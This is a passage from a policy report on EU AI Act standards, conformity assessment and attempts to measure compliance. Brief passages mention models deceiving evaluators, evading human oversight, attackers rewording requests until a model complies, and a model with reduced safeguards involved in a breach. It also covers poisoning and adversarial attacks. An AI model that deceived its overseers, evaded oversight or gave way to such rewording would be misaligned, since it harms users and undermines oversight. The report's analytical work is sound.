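| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | Public enquiry since 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
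| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In preparation | No date found |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Public enquiry since 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In preparation | No date found |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | In preparation | No date found |

The draft standard on logging, transparency and oversight, prEN 18229-1, is due to be published three months after the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the request may need an extension. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, it would cite prEN 18229-1 around the end of August 2027, only three months before the rules begin to apply.

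Sources also disagree about how CEN and CENELEC have divided the work. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate parts of prEN 18229 and has no entry for accuracy and robustness. BSI gives the division shown in the table, and the May 2026 draft on risk management matches it for at least the first part. The committee may have split the document since then.

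### Risk management: a process without a limit

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, turns this requirement into a procedure based on product safety. Several of its definitions come from standards for medical devices, whose manufacturers have long had to weigh a product's benefits against its possible harms.

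The draft covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can affect any of these. The draft explicitly excludes risks to the provider's own business.

The process has seven main steps:

1. The provider sets objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, and draws up a risk management plan.
2. It describes the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and identifies what could cause harm.
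3. It estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
4. It compares each risk with its criteria.
5. It introduces measures to reduce risks and verifies that they work.
6. It evaluates the risks that remain, first one by one and then together.
7. It collects information before and after the system goes on sale, reviews it and acts on it.

Foreseeable misuse includes deliberate misuse, and the provider has to consider all relevant types of user. If busy recruiters are likely to look only at the hiring tool's top 20 applications, the provider must include that in its analysis, even if the instructions tell them to read every one.

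The draft separates a hazard (a possible source of harm) from the sequence of events that leads to harm. This helps a provider find several places to intervene. If a hiring tool uses old recruitment data that favours men, the provider can correct the data, change how the tool uses it, or change what recruiters see.

A separate clause ranks these measures by priority, as Article 9 already does. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, training they need. The provider therefore cannot use a warning in the manual to replace a design change it could reasonably make.

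Testing has its own plan, which can include trials in real conditions. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. The draft also requires a risk management file that records the whole process, so an authority could check whether the provider set its thresholds before it saw the results.

According to its scope section, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The software firm therefore decides how large a difference between men and women it will tolerate, just as developers that have signed the code of practice define their own risk tiers.

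The standard has to work for lifts, exam scoring and border control, and no single number would make sense for all of them. The draft still limits the provider's freedom somewhat. The criteria must be objective, and the provider must take account of generally accepted good practice. One annex covers the evidence that can support a criterion, and another explains how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights and how the protection of these rights varies.

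Both annexes are informative, however, so they give guidance but contain no binding requirements. Objective criteria can also be lenient. A maximum gap of ten percentage points is as objective as a maximum of one. An authority that finds the limit too generous would have to argue from the Act and good practice in recruitment, because the standard contains no number it could use.

The draft also depends on other unfinished texts. It lists prEN 18229-1 as a normative reference, so some of that document's content is part of the risk management requirements. If CEN and CENELEC publish the risk standard first, providers may be unable to apply all of it until prEN 18229-1 is ready.

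Publishing the standards one at a time also causes smaller problems. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 refers to Annex F of prEN 18228, the risk draft, for information on fundamental rights. By May 2026 the risk draft had no Annex F, and the material on fundamental rights was in Annex C. CEN and CENELEC may have corrected the reference in the final version of EN 18286, but they can still change the risk draft.

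The timing of the public enquiry differed between countries. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI risk management* (2026) gives a comment period of 15 May to 14 July and lists a formal vote as a later stage. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives 11 September to 11 November. Because the German comment period runs until mid-November, JTC 21 is unlikely to publish the standard by the end of 2026, the target CEN and CENELEC had set for the key standards.

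### Datasets and bias

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must know where the data came from and why it was collected. They must also look for and take measures against biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

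CEN and CENELEC are preparing two documents on this article. prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Separate documents make sense because a dataset that represents the population perfectly can still produce a biased tool, for example if it accurately records years of unfair decisions.

Neither document is likely to set one acceptable level of bias for all systems, for the same reason that prEN 18228 sets no acceptable level of risk. A standard could still make results comparable by specifying how to measure bias. In the hiring example, qualified women are 50% more likely than qualified men to be rejected (9% against 6%), but 97% as likely to get through (91% against 94%). Both figures are correct, and a firm free to choose will probably publish the second.

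Until the drafts are ready, providers can use existing documents. Portail Qualité lists a 2024 European technical report on data governance, the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality and a 2024 ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias. Under EN 18286 these count as "other standards", and the provider must justify using them.

### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and robust enough to cope with errors, faults and unexpected situations. The Act doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy, but providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

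prEN 18229-2 is meant to supply a method. It will have to deal with systems whose errors have very different consequences, so it will probably help providers choose suitable metrics and tests without setting a pass mark. More specialised documents can go into greater detail. JTC 21 is also working on prEN 18281, which covers methods for evaluating computer vision, and ISO and IEC are preparing a standard on measuring performance in classification and recommendation tasks.

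### Logging, transparency and human oversight

prEN 18229-1 combines three duties that depend on one another. Under Article 12, a system must automatically record events, so that the provider and deployer can trace what happened. Article 13 requires instructions that explain what the system can do, where it fails and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's output, ignore it and stop the system.

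The hiring tool's log might record when the tool ranked an applicant, which version produced the ranking and whether the recruiter changed it. If the records show that recruiters almost never change a ranking, the firm has reason to doubt that human oversight works.

These duties are harder to express as numerical limits than accuracy is. The Act sets one such limit by normally requiring providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the enquiry on the draft began on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date of 12 February 2025.

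CEN and CENELEC could also adopt an international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Leon Smith reported in 2025 that its drafters had reached consensus, but that EN 18286, which had been behind it, was now closer to a vote. ISO/IEC 24970 was still in development in July 2026.

### Cybersecurity

prEN 18282 serves Article 15(5), which requires protection against people who try to change how a system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses. According to iTeh Standards, the draft deals with five kinds of problem:

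- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates a pre-trained component
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail
- attacks on confidentiality, for example to extract personal data
- flaws in the model itself

For each of them, the draft has requirements on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV to raise their ranking. The software firm would first consider whether the tool is vulnerable to such text and who might use it, then choose safeguards and test them. Testing can include red teams, groups that attack the system on the provider's behalf.

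The draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a safeguard achieves its purpose and includes a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. It is therefore more specific than the draft on risk management, but still leaves room for judgement. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against every attack, and it leaves ordinary IT security to other standards.

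The draft uses the Act's definition of risk but defines "cybersecurity risk" separately, with a note that refers to harm to an organisation. This may cause trouble when the Commission assesses the text, because it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly for treating risk in this way. If cybersecurity were handled apart from risks to people, a provider could protect its own servers well and pay too little attention to applicants. The draft does link cybersecurity to the wider process of managing risks to people, which may be enough to resolve the conflict.

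### A hiring tool that makes more mistakes with women

The software firm tests its tool on 1,200 male and 800 female applicants whom experienced recruiters have judged qualified. The tool wrongly rejects 72 men and 72 women, so its error rates are 6% for men and 9% for women, a gap of three percentage points.

**Risk management.** Before the test, the firm set a maximum gap of two percentage points and recorded its evidence for that limit in the risk management file. The hazard is a tool that has learned from biased decisions. Harm occurs when the tool ranks a qualified woman too low, a recruiter never opens her application, and she loses the chance of a job because of her sex. If 10,000 qualified women apply each year, the tool wrongly rejects 900 of them, 300 more than it would at the men's rate. That three-point gap exceeds the firm's limit, so the firm has to reduce it.

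**Datasets and bias.** The firm examines its training data and finds that past recruiters often rejected people with career breaks, most of whom were women. The data accurately records those decisions, but they are a poor guide to who can work as a cashier. The firm has experts reassess these cases, retrains the tool and tests it on 2,000 new applicants, with the same numbers of men and women as in the previous test. The tool now wrongly rejects 78 men (6.5%) and 64 women (8%). The gap has fallen to 1.5 percentage points, although the tool makes slightly more mistakes with men than it did before.

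**Accuracy.** The overall error rate has hardly changed, from 7.2% to 7.1%. Reporting only this figure would hide both the original problem and the improvement, so the firm should give separate error rates for men and women in its instructions.

It also has to consider chance. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much the result would vary between test groups of this size, is

√(0.065 × 0.935 / 1,200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 800) ≈ 0.012

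or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from −0.8 to 3.8 points. The true gap could therefore still be well above the firm's limit of two. To bring the upper end of the interval down to two points, the firm would need about 20,600 qualified applicants of each sex, assuming the error rates stayed the same. Few small companies have that much data.

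The tool therefore passes if the firm's criterion requires the measured gap to be below two points, but fails if it requires 95% confidence that the true gap is below two points. A standard could settle this by prescribing how to deal with uncertainty, without setting the limit itself. A competitor with a four-point limit could have sold the original tool without retraining it, and under prEN 18228 an authority that objected would have to challenge the evidence behind that limit.

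## How a high-risk system is assessed before it is sold

The software firm's hiring tool now has a measured gap of 1.5 percentage points between men and women. The tool needs a conformity assessment before the firm can sell it, and Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out that assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page does not yet include the AI Omnibus changes, but the table below does.

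| Kind of system | Who checks it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, credit and exams | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant cited standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under its own law, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
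| AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars and now machinery | Whoever checks the product, under its own law alone | Depends on the product law |

Some guides list more systems as needing assessment by a notified body than the Act does. Bauer Group's *Conformity Assessment*, for example, includes critical infrastructure and some law enforcement systems, but under Article 43 the provider assesses both.

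### The provider's own check: a hiring tool

Annex VI of the Act calls the provider's own check "internal control". The software firm first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets each requirement for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

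The employees who built the tool may check it themselves, and the firm does not have to send its file to anyone. The firm cannot choose the Act's notified-body procedure, because Article 43 prescribes internal control for hiring tools. It could pay a consultant for a second opinion or get a certificate for EN 18286, the standard on quality management. But as Naderi and colleagues point out, EN 18286 is not a procedure for assessing products, so a certificate would not replace the firm's own check.

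If the tool passes, the firm has three things left to do before the sale:

1. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years.
2. It adds the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. For software, this can be a digital mark that users can easily find.
3. It registers itself and the tool in the EU's public database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, the declaration and the instructions for use, which state how accurate the tool is. The technical documentation stays private.

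The AI Omnibus lets smaller companies describe their system on a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design and notified bodies will have to accept. The Commission must also publish a template for post-sale monitoring plans, but its deadline is 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for hiring tools begin.

### Assessment by a notified body: face recognition

Suppose a company wants to sell cameras that pick out banned fans at stadium gates. Under the procedure described on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body would examine the company's quality management and the product's technical documentation.

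For the first part, the company submits its quality management documents, a list of the AI systems they cover, and the technical documentation for each system. It must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and explains its decision.

For the second part, the notified body can look well beyond the documents:

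- It gets full access to the data used to train, validate and test the system, where this is relevant and necessary for its work. It may do this through a remote connection.
- It can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It can examine the model and its parameters only if this is necessary and every other reasonable way of checking has failed. It must give reasons for the request.

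An assessor of the stadium cameras might check whether the training photographs include enough people of different ages and skin colours, and then measure the error rates on photographs the company has never seen. The restriction on access to parameters probably matters little for this test, because an assessor can learn more about recognition errors from the system's answers than from its parameters.

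If the cameras meet the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. Under Article 44, a certificate for a system in the Annex III areas lasts at most four years, and the company can apply to renew it. The company then signs the declaration, adds the CE marking with the notified body's identification number and registers the system.

If the cameras fail the assessment, the notified body must give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before applying again. The company cannot easily take the same product to a more lenient assessor, because Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell each other about refusals.

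After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits, can visit the premises where the company develops its systems, and may test certified systems again. A company that checks its own product has no notified body monitoring it, although a national authority can investigate it.

When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body. For these uses, the market surveillance authority will usually be a data protection authority, which knows privacy law but may have few staff who can test face recognition. It may also have to investigate a system it approved itself.

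### Can the camera company avoid the notified body?

The Act allows providers of biometric systems to use internal control if they have applied harmonised standards in full. Article 43(1) refers to standards for the requirements in Section 2, such as accuracy and human oversight. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is in Section 3, so applying it does not qualify the camera company for internal control. The company needs a notified body because it has no harmonised standards to apply for Section 2.

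Given the state of the drafts, that may still be true when the rules begin in December 2027.

It will be harder to tell whether the camera company needs an outside assessment when the Commission has cited only some of these standards. For regulated products, Article 43(3) lets a provider skip an outside assessment only if it has applied standards "covering all requirements set out in Section 2". The paragraph on biometrics lacks those words, so the company could argue that applying a cited standard on risk management alone would let it check its own product.

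This argument is weak. The provider must use a notified body where harmonised standards "do not exist", and none would exist for the remaining requirements. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider also needs a notified body for the restricted part. It would be strange to require an outside check of one doubtful clause but not of a requirement that has no standard at all.

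Once all the standards are in place, however, any provider that follows them will be able to use the exception. A provider could apply even good standards badly, and no outsider would check its work before the sale. The outside assessment of face recognition could therefore be temporary.

### AI in a medical device

The EU's medical device law already requires a notified body to assess software that detects strokes on brain scans. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the same assessment also covers that Act's requirements. The notified body checks the software's training data, logs and human oversight as well as its safety and clinical performance.

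The AI Omnibus made clear that this assessment includes the quality management system required by the AI Act. The manufacturer can add those requirements to its existing quality system for devices. The notified body may examine data, demand tests and carry out audits under the same rules as for the stadium cameras. The manufacturer then signs a single declaration for both laws. It does not have to enter the software in the AI Act's database, because that duty applies only to systems in the Annex III areas.

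Medical device companies had hoped that legislators would lighten their requirements by moving their products to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, argues that developers would have faced the same requirements, because legislators would have written them into the device law instead. It also says that late standards will make assessments more complex, presumably because assessors will have to judge each manufacturer's own method.

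Some of the overlap may disappear. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers do not also have to meet the matching AI Act requirement. Manufacturers therefore will not know the final scope of the assessment until a year before the rules begin to apply.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The AI Omnibus confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds a high-risk AI component. To use it, the manufacturer must also apply cited standards, or common specifications, that cover every requirement in Section 2. Until these exist, the manufacturer will in practice need an outside assessor.

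### Machinery, cybersecurity and the AI Office

The AI Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. An industrial robot with an AI system that stops its arm when a worker comes too close will no longer be assessed under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, manufacturers can use those cited under the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity with the machinery rules. Manufacturers will have one law to follow, but the protection of workers now depends on how fully the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements.

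A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and legislators repeated it in the AI Omnibus to make it more visible, according to a recital in the EUR-Lex text. It could help a provider that has no cited AI standard on cybersecurity to follow, but it doesn't cover the AI Act's other requirements.

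The AI Office has also become responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises. This responsibility covers few products, because most high-risk systems need no outside assessment and national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products when a company builds it on its own model. It mainly covers biometric systems, such as an emotion recognition feature that a model developer builds on its own model, or face recognition on a very large online platform.

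The provider of such a system applies to the Commission, which must give the work to a notified body. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union let the Commission take the work away if the notified body does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly but, unlike the camera company, apparently does not choose it. The notified body therefore has one less reason to be lenient, since pleasing the provider would not win it the next contract. However, the AI Office might later have to investigate a system that a notified body had approved on the Office's behalf.

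### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", since reassessing a system after every software update would be impractical. Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

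Suppose the software firm wrote in its technical documentation that it would retrain the hiring tool every three months on new applications, and that it would release a new version only if the gap between men and women stayed below two percentage points. An update within these limits needs no new assessment, because Article 43 explicitly exempts such changes to systems that continue to learn after release.

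If the firm starts selling the tool for choosing which employees to promote, it has changed the intended purpose and must assess the tool again. It must also do so if it replaces the underlying language model with one that makes more mistakes on certain CVs, unless it had planned for this. Changing the colour of the buttons would not normally require a new assessment.

The tool's rankings may shift suddenly if the language model's developer replaces the model with a new version, even when the firm itself changes nothing. The firm then has to find out whether the tool still complies, so it would be wise to agree with the developer on advance notice and to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

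A provider can reduce the number of new assessments by describing its planned changes broadly. For the cameras, a notified body can reject a description that is too vague. The provider must also tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The software firm decides for itself whether a change needs a new assessment.

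### How ready are the assessors?

Before a testing company can issue certificates under the AI Act, a member state's notifying authority must designate it as a notified body and notify the Commission and the other member states. An accreditation body may first confirm the company's competence, but accreditation does not replace these steps.

At least two companies have reached the first stage. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that the German testing company DEKRA was the first accredited to assess biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, and BSI (2026) announced on 24 March that it had temporary accreditation from the same council. Both accreditations cover remote identification, emotion recognition and systems that categorise people by their biometric data. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* page calls the company an "accredited certification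 body" and does not call it a notified body.

The European Commission must publish a list of the bodies designated under the AI Act, according to its *Article 35* page. It is unclear how many were on the list in early December 2026, but there were probably very few or none. In an undated notice, the testing company TÜV SÜD describes the designation procedures as "still ongoing". Team-NB expected in 2026 that the procedures might not start until early 2027, because the EU and the member states first had to adopt detailed rules. It warned of bottlenecks and of a "failed implementation" for medical devices.

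Team-NB's members would benefit from simpler designation, but their warning is plausible. In 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers several more years to meet new medical device rules, partly because notified bodies could not handle the work in time. If designations under the AI Act begin in January 2027, there will be 19 months to designate notified bodies and assess the first medical devices, and 11 months to do the same for biometric systems.

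The AI Omnibus is meant to speed this up. A testing company can submit a single application under the AI Act and a product law, and be assessed once, if the product law also provides for such a procedure. A new list of codes defines what each body may assess. The codes distinguish, for example, between machine learning on images and systems based on generative AI, so the total number of notified bodies will be a poor guide to whether a particular provider can find one to assess its system.

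Existing notified bodies for medical devices can also assess AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, if their earlier approval covered certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. Under the recital, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it six months before the rules for medical devices begin. But the amended article sets only the deadline for applying, so the bodies have a good argument that they may continue while they wait for a decision.

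Demand for biometric assessments is also uncertain. A testing company has to hire specialists and go through designation, but many of its customers may switch to internal control once the standards are ready. This may discourage some companies from entering the market.

National authorities are also behind schedule. Gao reports from a European Parliament briefing that only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact by March 2026. A new German law made the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) the market surveillance authority only on 29 July, almost a year after the EU deadline. The Future of Life Institute's June count, which found nine clear cases, is still the latest for all 27 countries. The authorities are at least discussing the problem. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) lists assessment before sale among the topics at the AI Board's meeting on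 17 September.

### Should companies check their own high-risk systems?

Developers can approve their own AI systems for ranking job applicants or helping decide who gets a loan, a university place or asylum. By contrast, an outside body must assess a lift before anyone rides in it. The developer of such an AI system judges the evidence and also earns money if the product passes. In the hiring example, the developer also chose the two-point limit that its tool had to meet.

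Mistakes in a hiring tool may also stay hidden longer than faults in a lift. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the tool ranked her, and she cannot compare her result with those of similar men. If the firm misreads its own test, many people may lose the chance of a job before anyone notices the error.

Defenders of self-assessment point out that notified bodies charge for their work and that a provider may have to wait for a decision each time it makes an important change. A large company can handle both more easily than a firm with ten employees. The delay could also discourage updates that would make a tool fairer. Most of these systems also cannot physically injure anyone, although a person can still wrongly lose a job or a claim for asylum because of them.

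The shortage of assessors is a better argument, at least for now. If every hiring, credit and exam system needed a certificate by December 2027, providers would be competing for very few assessors, and good products would be delayed along with bad ones. Outside assessors are also not completely neutral, because the provider normally chooses and pays them.

Even after a self-assessment, a market surveillance authority can test the product and order its withdrawal. Fines for breaching a provider's main duties have the same upper limit as those for model providers, except that small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones too, face the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. For a firm with a turnover of €20 million, the limit is 3%, or €600,000.

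But a fine deters a company only if someone is likely to find the breach. Authorities that have just opened, or don't yet exist, will not inspect many hiring tools in 2028. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the German testing industry's association, welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur but called for capable market surveillance to be built up quickly. Under the AI Omnibus, equality bodies request a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, so a weak authority could slow their investigations.

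Self-assessment is therefore a reasonable way to start, but the case for keeping it depends on authorities regularly inspecting products after sale. They could choose products at random from the EU database rather than wait for complaints from people who don't know that a tool has harmed them.

The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other seven areas through a delegated act. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. A shortage of notified bodies could delay the requirement, but testing companies have little reason to train assessors until assessments are required. Article 43 also allows the Commission to require only parts of the notified-body procedure. It could start by having outside assessors review the tests for hiring and credit tools, which would take far fewer people than a full assessment of every high-risk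 system.

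## Whether compliance can be measured

Random inspections of hiring tools would help only if inspectors could tell which tools comply. The AI Office needs the same ability when it reads a Model Report. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure compliance, some by testing models and others by grading the documents that companies publish. None has produced a number that could decide a case, but some of their results would help an authority choose what to investigate.

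### Turning the law into benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the whole Act into benchmarks before the code of practice existed. They derived technical requirements from the six ethical principles in one of the Act's recitals and looked for benchmarks for each one. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 language models. Nine were open models, including several versions of Llama, and the other three were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

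Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 out of 1, with GPT-4 Turbo the highest. No model scored above 0.68 on non-discrimination and fairness. These models are long out of date, but the gaps in the tests are still instructive. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data, because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them. The researchers found no adequate test for explainability, and they left out the quality of the training data because they could not see the data.

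Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how much of the code of practice popular benchmarks cover. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which appear in the public documents of leading developers. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which of the code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each question tests, but didn't test any models on the questions. They compared Gemini's decisions with those of human experts on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

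| Capability or propensity named in the code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
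| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

The three zeros all concern loss of control, one of the code's four compulsory risks. Even the 813 questions on misalignment are less useful than they look, because most come from philosophy exams and test whether a model can answer questions about ethical theories, which a deceptive model could also do.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and the confidential evaluations that companies commission from specialists. Their survey of what developers use includes a SecureBio test, which OpenAI and Anthropic both cite, but it isn't among the six benchmarks they analysed. Their finding therefore applies only to well-known general benchmarks. Still, it means that a developer can't satisfy the code by reporting good results on these benchmarks alone.

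### Grading models on the code's four risks

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents an index built around the code's four compulsory risks. The researchers tested 18 models on 1,188 items chosen from 19 public benchmarks. The models came from nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Google, Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI.

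Each model first answers an item as published, then several reworded versions and another that takes place in a simulated workplace, with invented documents and an earlier conversation. The published version doesn't count towards the score, because the model may have seen it in training. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The index has an average over all the altered versions and a "worst case", which uses only the lowest score for each item.

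| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Across the 18 models, each model's worst-case score was 15 to 37 points below its average. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 have the same average, but Llama scores much lower when only its weakest answers count. The worst-case score is more relevant to misuse because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies.

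Some of the drop, though, occurs because the worst-case score counts an item as safe only if the model answers all five versions safely. A model that gives unsafe answers at random 10% of the time would average 90, but its worst-case score would be about 59 (0.9^5 = 0.59). Claude Haiku 4.5 has about the same average but a worst-case score of 73, which suggests that its failures cluster on particular items.

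Users of the index can also choose how much a model's general capability should count against it. The formula is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on a separate index and w is the weight the user gives to capability. Take a capable model with s = 81 and c = 64, and a weak one with s = 36 and c = 10. If capability doesn't count (w = 0), the capable model leads by 81 to 36. At w = 0.5 it scores √(81 × 36) = 54, and the weak model scores √(36 × 90) ≈ 57, so the order reverses. Nothing in the Act says which weight is right.

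The rewording also caused problems, since a human rater judged that only 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the same harm, and only 67% of those on manipulation did. A more basic limit is that the index mostly measures whether a model goes along with a harmful request, while the code also covers how much the model could help an attacker who had removed its safeguards.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores fairly well on the index, yet it was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach. The version involved had reduced safeguards and access to real computers, while the index uses only text scenarios.

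### Grading what companies publish

After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks similar to the Frameworks the code requires. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored them for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

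The code covers some of the areas where the twelve companies scored lowest. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

These scores don't show that any signatory has broken the code. The criteria are SaferAI's own, and only some resemble the code's measures. The AI Office also receives an unredacted Framework that may contain much more than the public document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its older, fuller policy.

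The rankings also depend heavily on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Projects like AI Lab Watch also count work such as safety research, whereas SaferAI looked only at written commitments. The paper discloses that SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

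Companies don't always keep their written commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised to share its evaluation results. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept them inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Companies have good reason not to publicize their security measures, so outsiders may have missed some of them.

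### Checking the summaries of training data

The summary of training content is one of the few documents that the Act requires model providers to publish, so outsiders can check whether it exists. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, and a similar document from Microsoft that didn't mention the Act. They graded all five on up to 242 points based on the AI Office's template.

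| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

A missing summary isn't always a breach, since some of these companies' models may still be in the transition period that runs until August 2027. The search also took place before the Commission could fine anyone, so it can't show how companies responded to the AI Office's requests in August.

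The graders had only the documents, so a provider could get a high grade for filling in the form clearly even if it had left out a dataset. Bria AI scored well while disclosing relatively little, because it trained only on licensed data and the template requires little detail about such data. The graders also treated optional fields as compulsory, so a provider could meet its legal duty and still lose points.

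### Online compliance checkers

The software firm with the hiring tool might use one of the many websites that offer to check compliance with the Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them, including COMPL-AI and the Commission's own checker, in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They entered six imaginary cases, including a tool that screens CVs, into the eight checkers that use questionnaires, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

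Ten of the 12 checkers covered the rules on whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data governance and accuracy. The firm would probably learn that its tool is high-risk, which it could have read in the Act, but not whether its tests are good enough. These requirements are hard to check with a questionnaire because the answers depend on evidence about the product.

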